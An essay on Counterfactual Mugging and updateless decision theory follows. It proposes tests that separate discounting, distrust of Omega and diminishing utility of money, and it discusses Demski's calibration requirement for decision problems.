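A binding contract offered before the toss distinguishes an agent that doubts Omega from one that applies a discount. LessWrong's reference page on the problem describes general agreement that people should commit in advance if they can; the dispute is over what to do if they have not. This agreement holds only for people who believe Omega. Suppose the payment is $100, the prize is $150, and λ and r are both 0.5. If a dishonest Omega also asks only on tails, both agents refuse to pay after tails. Before the toss, the discounting agent values the contract at $25 and signs. The doubting agent values it at ½ × 0.5 × 150 − ½ × 100 = −$12.50, so it declines.

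The contract also makes it possible to measure the discount in an agent that has doubts as well. Such an agent signs before the toss if rb > c, but pays afterwards without a contract only if λrb > c. Dividing the lowest prize for which it signs by the lowest prize for which it later pays gives λ, because r cancels out. An agent that signs for $125 but pays afterwards only for $250 has a λ of 0.5 and an r of 0.8. The simple method, which uses only the $250 prize, would give a λ of 0.4.

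Raising the prize can also make the agent more suspicious. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, readers imagined Omega asking for murders, and then for the destruction of a large part of the universe, in return for ever greater benefits on heads. One objection was that anyone who receives such an offer is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. If trust is inversely proportional to the prize, with r = 50/b, then rb is always $50 and the agent never pays $100. It then looks like an updating agent even if it cares fully about excluded worlds. It is safer to keep the prize fixed and lower the payment. If the prize is $100 and the agent pays once the request falls to $25, the estimate of λ is 0.25.

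Distrust may also explain some of the discomfort with weekly payments. The commenter who was willing to keep paying had one reservation, a reasonable doubt about the honesty of someone who does not mention the later payments in advance. To avoid this, Omega should announce the whole series before the toss.

### The diminishing value of money

Losing $100 can matter more than gaining $101, especially to someone with little money. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 LessWrong post, therefore uses utilities instead of dollars in its condition for paying: 0.5·U(−$100) + 0.5·U(+$10,000) > 0.

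Suppose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. A fully updateless agent with wealth W pays when

(W + b)(W − c) > W²

which means that b must be greater than cW/(W − c). At the switching point, c/b equals 1 − c/W. With $200, the agent appears to have a λ of 0.5. With $1,000, it appears to have a λ of 0.9, and with $10,000 one of 0.99. Even in the last case, it refuses Dai's $101 prize by about a cent, although it doesn't discount excluded worlds at all.

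This agent won't sign a contract for the $101 prize before the toss either, so the contract distinguishes it from a discounting agent but not from one that distrusts Omega. Reducing the stakes distinguishes it from both, because a discount or a doubt produces the same ratio at any scale, while the agent with $200 appears to have a λ of 0.995 when the payment is only $1. Replacing the money with chances of winning a single fixed prize also removes the effect, since a ten percent chance contributes twice as much expected utility as a five percent chance however the agent values money.

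The three explanations can be tested separately on an agent that refuses to pay $100 for a $150 prize after tails:

| Reason for refusing | Signs a contract before the toss | Pays if a trusted third party guarantees the prize | Pays $1 for a $1.50 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, λ = 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Distrust, r = 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Diminishing value, wealth of $200 | No | No | Yes |

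The third party must guarantee the prize before the toss, since nobody can collect it after tails. An agent with several of these reasons may fail more than one test, so it is best to use small stakes and a guaranteed prize from the start.

Loyalty can have the opposite effect and make λ seem too high. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a lottery with only two tickets left and a $10,000 prize. A neighbour, Bob, buys one ticket for $100 on behalf of a friend who is out. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. One person replied that the friend owes Bob the money. The odds and amounts are the same as Omega's, but others pointed out that the friend wants to protect the relationship and have Bob do such favours again. It was also unclear whether Bob would have handed over the winnings only to someone who would have repaid him. A person's willingness to repay Bob is therefore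 weak evidence of how much they care about excluded worlds.

### Whether intuitions about these cases are evidence

Small changes in wording can alter people's answers. LessWrong's page on the *Counterfactual Mugging* reports an argument by Yudkowsky that most people say they would pay if Omega regularly makes such offers. But regular offers also give people an ordinary reason to pay, because doing so might win them the next prize. Their answers may change because they see this advantage, not because they care more about the heads world.

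Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that people often give Omega a long history of correct predictions to make such stories easier to accept. Demski thinks the history also matters because a real agent would need it to recognise the problem. Without it, an answer may be a sensible response to a different problem, in which a stranger makes an unlikely claim.

Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* (2026) sets a stricter requirement. Decision theorists often describe a problem by giving the agent's beliefs and available actions. Demski calls this description a "decision-point" and argues that a decision problem should be a process that can be run with different decision procedures. The process may consult the procedure at several decision-points, including ones that arise only in Omega's imagination. The problem is calibrated for a procedure if the credence it gives the procedure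 in each claim matches how often that claim is true when the procedure makes the decisions.

The Smoking Lesion is an example of a badly calibrated problem. In it, a genetic condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. An agent that knows it follows this theory knows that it will smoke whether or not it has the condition, so the correlation in the wider population doesn't apply to it. If the problem's setup has the agent believe otherwise, that belief is false, and the agent's choice is poor evidence against its decision theory.

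One version of the requirement, observation calibration, is that the agent's probabilities after each observation must equal the true ones given it, unless the observation never occurs. The ordinary mugging passes this test for every rule in the table. Half the time the coin lands tails and Omega asks for money, whatever the agent would reply, and the agent is right to believe that the coin landed tails. The medicine case and the two-sided mugging pass too.

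In the hitchhiker's case, a traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches town if the driver is infallible. The intuition that someone already safe should keep the money is then about a situation no such traveller is ever in. If the driver is wrong one time in a hundred, some who would refuse do reach town and keep the money, so the intuition is at least about people who could exist. The policy of refusing then has an average value of −$990,000, and the policy of paying −$10,990.

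The button problem passes the same test. Humanity has survived in 99 percent of cases where the agent holding the button would press it, and in one percent of cases where the agent would not. A calibrated problem has to give the two kinds of agent these different beliefs. The discounting agent then has correct beliefs but still accepts a pointless loss, so we cannot blame its mistake on misleading information.

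In the sky-colour mugging, the result depends on where the process starts. If it starts before Omega's coin toss, a policy of paying does better on average. If it starts with people who already live under a blue sky, paying only loses money. Both versions are calibrated, so the calibration requirement doesn't determine which prior the agent should use.

*Coherent Care* also considers the philosopher David Lewis's objection that decision theory should be able to advise people who are only partly rational and don't know themselves well. Demski replies that someone designing an agent wouldn't build in such a flaw, and that calibration stands in for what an agent would learn about itself over time. This reply is a good reason to use calibrated problems when choosing a design, but a weaker reason to dismiss people's intuitions, since people often don't know whether they would pay Omega until they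 have to decide.

Calibration alone does not favour paying either. Demski concludes that updateless choice is best in observation-calibrated problems if we judge a procedure by its average performance. Someone who refuses to pay Omega after seeing tails can accept that the problem is calibrated and still reject an average that includes the heads world, which their observation has ruled out.

A second version, subjective-state calibration, also requires imagined agents to have accurate beliefs. An agent that Omega imagines must know that it might exist only in Omega's prediction, and a real agent in the same state of mind must allow for this too. The request for money is then compatible with either side of the coin, so it no longer excludes the heads world. If we describe worlds by their objective properties, a discounting agent that cares about money outside the prediction gives both sides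 full weight and pays for any prize above $100, whatever its λ, so even the ordinary mugging cannot measure a discount under this version.
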